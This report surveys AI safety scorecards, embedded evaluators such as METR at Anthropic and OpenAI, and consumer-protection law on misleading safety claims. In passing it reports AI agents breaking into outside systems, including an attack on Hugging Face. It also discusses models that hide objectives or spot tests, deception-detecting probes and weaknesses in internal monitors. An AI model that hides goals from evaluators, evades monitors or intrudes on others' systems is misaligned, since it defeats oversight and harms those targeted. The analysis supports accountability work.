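SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risks, scores only companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, for instance as a number of deaths. A framework gets between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion, and "we may consider" earns less than "we will". Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8.

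SaferAI deliberately chose a standard that no AI company meets, so Anthropic's score of 34 percent doesn't mean that it does a third of what safety requires. A company that copied the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54 percent, which is a more useful point of comparison. The typical company could therefore triple its score without inventing anything. There was nothing to copy on one criterion, because none of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

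Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the promise to pause training that Anthropic removed in February 2026. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that came third with 24 percent. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about topics such as training data, energy use, risk testing and how people use their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was just over 40, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the drop may come from new questions and new companies, but some companies did disclose less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train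 its model, but not in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

### Comparing the rankings

| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House promises, end of 2024 | Stelling and colleagues: safety frameworks, 2025 | Wan and colleagues: disclosure, 2025 | Future of Life Institute: safety practices, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
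| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | Middle group | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | Middle group | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | Middle group | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not scored | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | Middle group | D+ |
| IBM | 53% | Not scored | 95 out of 100 | Not graded |
| xAI | Not scored | 16% | 14 out of 100 | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in three of the four scorecards. This is some evidence that they document their safety work better than their competitors, but the scorecards are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and much of the underlying evidence, from SaferAI. If SaferAI misread a framework, the institute's panel could have repeated the mistake. Two researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on both the White House study and the Transparency Index.

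Meta's ranking depends heavily on what a scorecard measures. Stelling and colleagues put it one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a broader scorecard they cite, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues explain that they score only explicit commitments, and that Meta's framework described threats and monitoring more concretely, while Google DeepMind's left more to the company's discretion. The broader scorecards also credit published safety research, which helps Google DeepMind.

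IBM ranked first for transparency but seventh in the White House study, where it got no points for red-teaming or for protecting model weights. The studies cover different dates, but both results could hold at the same time, because a company can be very open about where its training data came from and still publish little about how it attacks its own models to find weaknesses.

### When a company publishes nothing

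Suppose one company lets only 20 engineers access its model weights and another lets 2,000 employees copy them, and neither has published anything about it. Both would score zero on weight security in the White House study. The Future of Life Institute left weight security out of its index because companies rarely disclose it. Failing to disclose it therefore lowers a company's score in the study but has no direct effect on its score in the index.

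Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence that they had kept their word. They defend giving a zero when a company disclosed nothing on the grounds that the commitments were public and prominent, and that the companies had spoken in favor of transparency. They also accept that publishing every detail of a security system would help thieves. But some companies had published a little about each kind of protection. Anthropic, for example, got a point for a policy indicating that it had a program against insider threats, which would be of little use to a thief.

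This is a good defense of the score as a measure of assurance. A hospital can't rely on precautions it has never heard about, and O'Neill's view that whoever wants trust must supply usable evidence supports a score of zero. It is a much weaker defense of the score as a measure of security, because the 11 companies that scored zero had published too little, and some of them may protect their weights well.

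### Documents and conduct

The opposite error is to give a company credit for conduct because it has published a document. All 16 signatories in the White House study got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They chose to credit constructive steps even when a company also did something that undermined the same goal.

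Stelling and colleagues also assume that companies do what their frameworks say, though they note that xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card. They check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a company could score well for setting a danger threshold that is far too high. The Future of Life Institute also has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls "a significant limitation".

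The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so its reviewers could not have known that OpenAI's agents would hack Hugging Face in July. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, though with only a C+, because of the company's broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. But the six indicators in that domain cover which dangers a company tests for and who checks the results, not how securely it confines a model during a test. Controls on models used inside the company come under existential safety, where OpenAI got a D+.

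Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into other organizations' systems, and a company that has disclosed no break-ins may have looked less carefully, so it would be unfair to conclude that the ranking was reversed. Comparing the models gives more direct evidence. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that scores how models behave as agents. The scores varied widely between models.

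### The panel's views

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One reviewer, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, gave a dire warning about AI at a UN conference around the time the index appeared. Two of the 37 indicators also reward agreement or cooperation with campaigners. One is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, though a company could reject that call and still run its tests honestly. The other is whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

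The institute replies that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that the reviewers graded against absolute standards. People who have spent years studying extreme risks are also likely to know the most about them. Still, including some experts who think such risks are remote would make the grades more convincing to readers who don't already agree.

Recalculating the grades without existential safety, the domain where the panel's concerns should matter most, partly tests how much those concerns affect the results. Anthropic would rise to a B- and OpenAI to a C+, while Google DeepMind would stay at a C and Meta at a D+. The order of the top four would not change. So the panel's pessimism about extreme risks lowers the grades somewhat, but doesn't explain why Anthropic ranks above Meta. This test doesn't show whether the reviewers' views also affected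 their grades in the other five domains.

Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalizes companies that let anyone download their models. It told Axios that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The complaint is fair for some indicators. One measures whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once they have the weights. But Mistral could publish a safety framework without closing its models. It promised one at the Seoul summit in 2024 and had not published it when Stelling and colleagues did their assessment. Mistral was also in the bottom group of the Transparency Index, although developers of open models usually did better than others on that index.

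### Writing for the rubric

Companies that know what earns points can write their documents to score well. Adobe scored 11 out of 30 (37 percent) in the White House study. Joining the Frontier Model Forum would probably have earned it two more points for sharing information, raising its score to 43 percent without any additional safety testing.

The Transparency Index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, after the researchers began asking companies to submit reports. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepare their own reports and discuss them with the researchers score considerably higher, so some of the difference in scores reflects the effort a company puts into the index. But the 2024 reports also disclosed new information, on about 17 indicators per company, and the index is meant to encourage such disclosure.

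This is a bigger problem for scorecards that are supposed to measure safety. The Future of Life Institute lists ways for companies to improve their future scores "with relatively modest effort", but some of them, such as building a substantial safety team at xAI, would be expensive. Others require much less, such as publicizing a whistleblower policy, which a company could do without making employees feel any safer about speaking up.

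Meta moved from sixth place to fourth, and the institute credits it with a more detailed framework. But the April 2026 revision, which added many commitments, also loosened Meta's rule on releasing high-risk models. The reviewers noticed this, but a simple checklist of the subjects a framework covers would have included the additions and could easily have missed the looser rule.

SB 53 makes it riskier to write promises just for a better score, because a firmer promise that earns points from SaferAI can also create a legal duty. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments create legal exposure, but argue that frameworks exist to provide this kind of accountability. Whether a better score is worth the legal risk probably depends on how much customers and investors care about the scores. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions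 inside companies. However, he is not a neutral source, and xAI stopped answering the survey this year.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* recommends that buyers use the grades to compare how suppliers are governed, not to rank their products. A hospital group whose chatbot depends on a developer's model could learn more from individual indicators than from a total score. The Transparency Index covers whether the developer publishes a log of changes to the model and how long it keeps users' data, which both matter to the hospital. The total score combines these with other indicators, such as how much water the developer used in training. Where a developer scores zero on something the hospital needs to know, the hospital can ask for the evidence in confidence before signing a contract.

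## What independent evaluators can check with inside access

A hospital that persuades a developer to share its evidence in confidence still needs someone who can judge that evidence. Independent evaluators have the expertise, and since March 2026 a few have worked inside developers' offices. The conclusions they can reach depend on what they examine and how much the developer lets them see.

### Tests, compliance reviews and audits

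A developer might promise to monitor all the AI agents its staff use and to investigate every alert. Outsiders could examine this promise by testing the model, reviewing whether the company followed its own framework, or auditing its practices as a whole.

| Assessment | Access it needs | What it could show about the promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model test | The model, ideally before release and with its safeguards off | Whether the model tries to evade a monitor |
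| Compliance review | Logs, records of decisions and interviews with staff | Whether the developer investigated every alert |
| Audit | All of the above, plus internal systems, training processes and the division of computing power | Whether the monitoring covers enough agents and would catch a serious problem |

A compliance review checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. It would show whether the developer's own monitor was switched on, which a model test can't, but a company with an undemanding framework would pass easily. Anthropic's policy includes a yearly outside review of this kind. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) expect such reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely, though at some cost and some risk to confidential information. Illinois has gone further than California by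 requiring large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its law, SB 315.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes full audits in which evaluators verify a developer's claims and judge its practices against outside standards. These audits would cover misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI, and would include models that the company uses only internally.

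Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's word and examine the whole organization. Only at level 4 could they rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers generally and level 2 soon for the leading ones. They think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so even an audit at a level they recommend could miss a determined deception. Several of the authors work for organizations that evaluate or insure AI and would benefit if audits became common, but that doesn't make the levels less useful.

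Evaluators can get the access they need by working inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements that give evaluators roughly the same access as an employee who does similar work. Until recently, most outside evaluators tested models through an external connection. Such tests could not have shown how securely OpenAI confined the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

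The first such assessment took place in March 2026, when one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The evaluator found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. A test through an external connection would have found none of them, although one person can't learn much about the whole company by examining part of one system.

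### What tests of behavior can't verify

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that even well-designed tests can't support some of the claims that laws and codes now call for. A test records what a model does. A model that conceals an objective whenever it recognizes a test produces the same results as a model with no such objective, so an evaluator can't tell them apart.

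This argument applies to claims that something is absent, such as hidden objectives, deception, or tendencies that could lead to a loss of control. It doesn't apply to claims about bias or about robustness within specified limits, or to evidence that a model has some ability. A model that plans a working cyberattack in a test can plan cyberattacks. A hospital can also learn most of what it needs to know from tests. If a chatbot ranks chest pain as urgent in 97 percent of realistic test messages, it will probably do about as well with real ones.

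The more reliably a model can hide something, the less a clean test result supports the claim that it is absent. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model would recognize every test and hide the objective, a clean result leaves the chance at 10 percent. But if it would reveal the objective in 5 percent of tests, it would pass 60 independent tests undetected only about 5 percent of the time, and 60 clean results would lower the chance to about 0.5 percent.

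Real tests are not independent in this way, because a model that recognizes one test will probably recognize similar ones. Seth and Sankarapu also cite experiments in which models from several developers distinguished tests from real use. Still, the example shows that their argument is strongest for models that almost never misbehave during tests. They say they would change their minds if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release using behavioral tests alone.

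Evaluators with inside access can examine a model's internal activity. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity. In one study, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. That is impressive, but less so if deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe that caught 95 of them would also flag 999 honest ones, so only about 9 percent of its alarms would be correct. Evaluators could use a probe to decide which responses to investigate, but not to prove that a model never deceives.

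Seth and Sankarapu propose combining probes with two other checks. Evaluators would disable parts of the model to see which ones produce a safe behavior, and compare the model before and after safety training. They could do some of this on secure hardware, without the developer handing over the model. The method is feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet fully feasible for the largest ones. Seth and Sankarapu accept that evidence from inside a model could be just as unreliable while looking more scientific, and they call this the strongest objection to their proposal.

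Another objection is that the laws require less than the paper's title suggests. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach and summarize its assessments, but not to prove that its model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu do distinguish between complying with a law and giving outsiders something they can verify. But that means part of the problem is reading a summary of test results, which a law can reasonably require, as proof that the model is safe. They also checked only four of the laws and other instruments in their inventory of 21 against the original text, though those four included SB 53.

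Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" has got ahead of the science. Companies rarely make standardized safety claims that someone could show to be false. They report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught their models to do well on those benchmarks without making them safer.

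### METR's new terms at Anthropic

METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before it got deeper access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

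In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive it. Six METR employees got company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. They can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's risk analyses, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

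Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of it would help people with bad intentions, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. So evaluators see the information and report their evidence and conclusions. This is a sensible way to handle secrets, but it works only if the evaluators can publish enough for others to assess their reasoning. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

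### How fast Anthropic's models were improving

Three weeks after that announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines whether AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. This matters for safety because a company whose models improve twice as fast has half as long to find and fix problems between one level of ability and the next.

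METR spent eleven weeks on the study, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

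Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They based the estimate partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

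METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

The risk report Anthropic published in August gave a somewhat different impression from the private version, which METR read. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated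 from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

Anthropic's published sentence matched its central estimate, so it wasn't simply false. But 2 was also the threshold in the company's own policy, and a reader would want to know that Anthropic might already have passed it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public report alone didn't reveal this difference, so discovering it took an evaluator who had read both versions.

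### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and used it to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions included estimates of progress in algorithms, details of what might slow the research down, and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where they depended on evidence it couldn't show. METR wrote that this left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

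Anthropic said it had aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who runs its Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details have commercial value and might help competitors speed up. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

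A company that wants the whole field to slow down has reason to keep a faster training method secret. A company protecting its profits would do the same, so the redactions are weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. The concern about speeding up rivals applies better to training methods than to forecasts. A rival that learned that Anthropic expected faster progress would not learn how to achieve it, unless the forecast also revealed the methods behind it.

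The redactions matter mainly because the estimate is close to the threshold of 2. Public figures range from 1.1 to 2.9, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic has passed it. METR's evaluators had more evidence, but readers have to trust their account of it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and urges Congress to subpoena the full report. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest giving unredacted audits to boards and, in some cases, regulators. Either step would let someone other than METR check the reasoning without giving rivals the details.

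### The threshold in the securities filing

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. It applies when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause, according to Cotra (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In early November, Anthropic told investors in its S-1, the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the redacted parts, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

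On November 10, five days after METR's report, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based this "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models.

The threshold counts expected progress as well as observed progress, so Anthropic had met it by November according to both its own account and Cotra's. The two accounts differ on when Anthropic first met it. If the company had already doubled its pace by August, it announced this about three months late. METR's findings make the August date plausible but don't establish it, partly because METR compared the recent pace with a period in which Anthropic may have been unusually slow.

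### Testing an evaluator's independence

An evaluator is independent if the company it assesses can't control what it finds or reports. That depends on who pays the evaluator, who grants access, who controls publication and who can withdraw from the arrangement.

METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Brundage and colleagues want more formal protection against such conflicts, including waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

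Anthropic decides what METR may see. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion by then, so the decision doesn't show that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But an auditor can't guarantee that its audit is complete if the client can cancel checks partway through. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer grant any reasonable request for information or give the evaluator a specific reason for refusing.

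METR controls its own conclusions, but Anthropic has control over much of the evidence METR may publish. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer redact sensitive information under a narrow definition, with the evaluator keeping editorial control so that the developer can't remove findings just because they are unfavorable. In November, Anthropic had a much broader right to redact "any non-public information." METR's right to disclose when a redaction mattered was a useful safeguard because it let METR tell readers which conclusions they couldn't check.

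Anthropic could also end the arrangement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, so they differ in this respect from embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to supervisors working inside banks. Gyges also points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

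These objections show that METR isn't an auditor in the sense a bank or investor would recognize. METR explained in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. But the objections don't show that its findings are worthless. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", partly because Anthropic had relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey. METR has criticized Anthropic more than once, even though it acknowledges that criticizing redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future.

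### OpenAI's outside testers and the three dismissals

Evaluators have had less access at OpenAI. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at the company investigating the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The evaluators' conclusions depended on what OpenAI chose to provide, regardless of who paid for the work.

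The evaluators were still able to publish unflattering findings. Bot Mutiny reported that METR and Redwood, in a three-week exercise at OpenAI, found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified the fixes. Altman has since promised evaluators employee-like access too. OpenAI can narrow or withdraw that access until the terms are binding.

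Joint assessments make it a little harder for a company to withdraw, because it would have to explain why it dropped out while its rivals stayed in. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the risks of internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

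Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI may have made employees less willing. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

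The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

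Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can raise a legitimate concern and break a confidentiality rule in the same conversation. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policies to judge whether OpenAI acted fairly. But even if OpenAI was right, employees who have read about the case may say less to evaluators. SB 53's protection for employees who report to the attorney general would probably not cover a conversation with METR, a private organization. OpenAI could make employees less reluctant to talk by publishing rules on what they may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

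### An industry standards body

Developers have also discussed an industry-wide standards body since Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one in July 2026. Such a body could solve some problems that METR can't. If every developer had to accept the same terms, none could choose a more lenient evaluator or remove a check halfway through. Shared criteria would also make results easier to compare.

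Its independence would depend on the same four conditions. If the largest developers paid for it voluntarily, one could threaten to stop paying after a bad finding. If they chose what it could inspect, it would have METR's problem with access at every company. It would also need the right to publish a negative result about a member. And if membership were voluntary, as in the effort OpenAI's Chris Lehane described in September, a company could leave just before an assessment it expected to fail.

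Gomez's comparison with credit-rating agencies raises a problem that those conditions don't cover. A body could be financially independent and still use criteria that favor the companies that helped write them. Smaller developers, independent experts, and representatives of customers such as hospitals would need seats on the body.

Brundage and colleagues propose a model that would give developers less control. They want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. The government would have final approval of the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. A developer could still hire and pay its own auditor, but an auditor that ignored serious problems to keep a client would risk losing the right to audit anyone.

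## When a safety statement misleads consumers

Governments can use existing deception law against AI companies that make misleading safety claims. The law applies to a company's advertisements, test reports and chief executive's speeches. It mostly deals with claims that have already reached the public, while evaluators can sometimes catch a false claim before anyone relies on it.

### The legal test

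The federal ban on deceptive business practices is in section 5 of the FTC Act, which doesn't define "deceptive". The FTC (1983) explained how it interprets the word in a letter to Congress, and lawyers still argue from that letter. State laws have their own wording, but many state courts look to the FTC's approach. A company deceives consumers under this test if:

- it makes a representation, omits something or follows a practice that is likely to mislead them;
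- they are acting reasonably in the circumstances; and
- the matter is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices or conduct.

The FTC doesn't have to show that a claim misled anyone, or that the company meant it to. It considers the overall impression an advertisement makes, so a true sentence in small print may not correct a false headline. An omission counts as deceptive if it makes what the company did say misleading. For example, a company could deceive people by advertising that its chatbot passed one suicide-prevention test and leaving out that it failed a harder one. But a company that makes no claim about such tests doesn't necessarily deceive anyone by withholding the results, even if consumers would benefit from knowing them.

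The requirement that consumers act reasonably protects companies from odd misreadings. A bakery may sell Danish pastry even if a few customers think it comes from Denmark. But if reasonable people could take a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is responsible for the false one. The FTC also judges an advertisement from the point of view of the audience it targets. Terminally ill people, for example, may believe exaggerated cure claims that their doctors would dismiss. The FTC would presumably judge a safety claim aimed at teenagers or their parents the same way.

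Materiality is usually the easiest element to prove for a safety claim, because the FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety matter to consumers.

### Facts, praise and forecasts

Regulators are most likely to win when a claim is specific enough to check. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and said it had developed the tool using a broad range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the FTC alleged the underlying model was trained mainly to classify academic writing. An order now bars Workado from making false or unsupported claims.

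The FTC under President Trump prefers cases in which the company itself misled consumers. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake customer reviews. It reasoned that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr itself deceived anyone, only that its users might.

Vague praise is much harder to challenge. Lawyers call it puffery, and the FTC generally ignores it because ordinary consumers don't take it seriously. Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, considers "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket" puffery in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). But calling a claim puffery doesn't always protect a seller. The FTC rejected that defense for a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle", because the phrase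 made the company's other exaggerated claims more believable.

A forecast can turn out wrong without being deceptive. Suppose a developer writes in January that it expects a new filter to block nearly all requests for suicide methods, but by June it blocks only 80 percent. The developer made an honest mistake if its January tests showed 98 percent, but it misled people about the basis for its forecast if those tests also showed 80 percent. The FTC may likewise act against an opinion that the speaker doesn't honestly hold. Altman's "We will get it right" would be very hard to challenge on this basis, because a prosecutor would have to show that he didn't believe it or that listeners took it as a statement of fact.

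### Three claims about a chatbot

Suppose a hospital group advertises its chatbot as "safe for patients". The group probably could not defend the claim as puffery, because patients take claims about medical safety more seriously than slogans. The meaning of "safe" is less clear. Some patients might think the chatbot never gives dangerous advice, others that doctors have tested it, and others only that it keeps their records private.

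The FTC could help settle this with a survey that shows the advertisement to 500 people and the same advertisement without the word "safe" to another 500. If 40 percent of the people who saw the word believed that doctors had tested the chatbot's advice, compared with 15 percent of the others, the word probably accounts for the 25-point difference. That result would be good evidence of deception if no doctor had tested the advice. However, a state might have to bring the case, because many hospitals are nonprofits and the FTC Act exempts genuine nonprofits.

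Suppose the developer states in its system card that it tested the model on 1,000 medical questions before release. If it used only 400, the claim is false and the FTC would presume it material. A claim that is literally true is harder to judge. The developer might have run the questions on an earlier version of the model without saying so, or left out that the model failed 80 of them. A reader would reasonably assume that the test covered the model on sale and went fairly well, so either omission could be deceptive.

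Finally, suppose the developer promises in its safety framework not to release any model that fails a test for biological weapons until it has added safeguards, and then releases one without them. Hardly any patients will have read the framework, so the developer could argue that its promise misled nobody. The FTC has still brought cases against companies that broke their privacy policies, which few people read either. But most of those cases settled, so courts have rarely had to rule on this argument.

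The hospital's purchasing staff are more likely than patients to have read the framework. The FTC protects some business customers. Its case against Air AI, for example, concerned claims made to entrepreneurs and small businesses, and resulted in a proposed order with an $18 million judgment. To show that the promise was material, the FTC could use testimony from the hospital's staff or evidence that the hospital paid more for this developer's model than a comparable one cost.

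It would still have to deal with the difference between a lie and a broken promise. If the developer meant to follow the framework when it published it but changed its mind a year later, it could argue that the original statement was true. The FTC lists failure to perform promised services as a deceptive practice, but a safety test isn't obviously a service the hospital bought. A developer that rewrites its framework the day before a release could also argue that it broke no promise. Courts haven't settled how the test applies to AI safety frameworks.

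### The FTC's investigation

In October 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for information about possible consumer-protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency had opened its investigation that summer. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26. The document demands run to 50 pages for each company and reportedly cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies.

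With both incident records and marketing materials, the FTC could compare what a company knew with what it told customers at the time. If a company logged an agent's escape in May and then described the test environment as secure in a June brochure, it would need to explain the discrepancy. But a subpoena is only a demand for evidence, and the FTC has announced no finding against either company.

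Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. It had also warned that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi wrote that the demand for testimony appears to confirm this. The demand is weak evidence of disproportionate scrutiny, because the FTC's spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, without naming them.

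### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have gone further than the FTC. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated the suits, used the same outside lawyers and repeated long passages word for word. All of the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans.

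The states suing OpenAI mainly allege that it told people, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. They also object to claims that it is "trustworthy and reliable". The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and help with suicide and violence. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reported that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT gets adequate safety testing.

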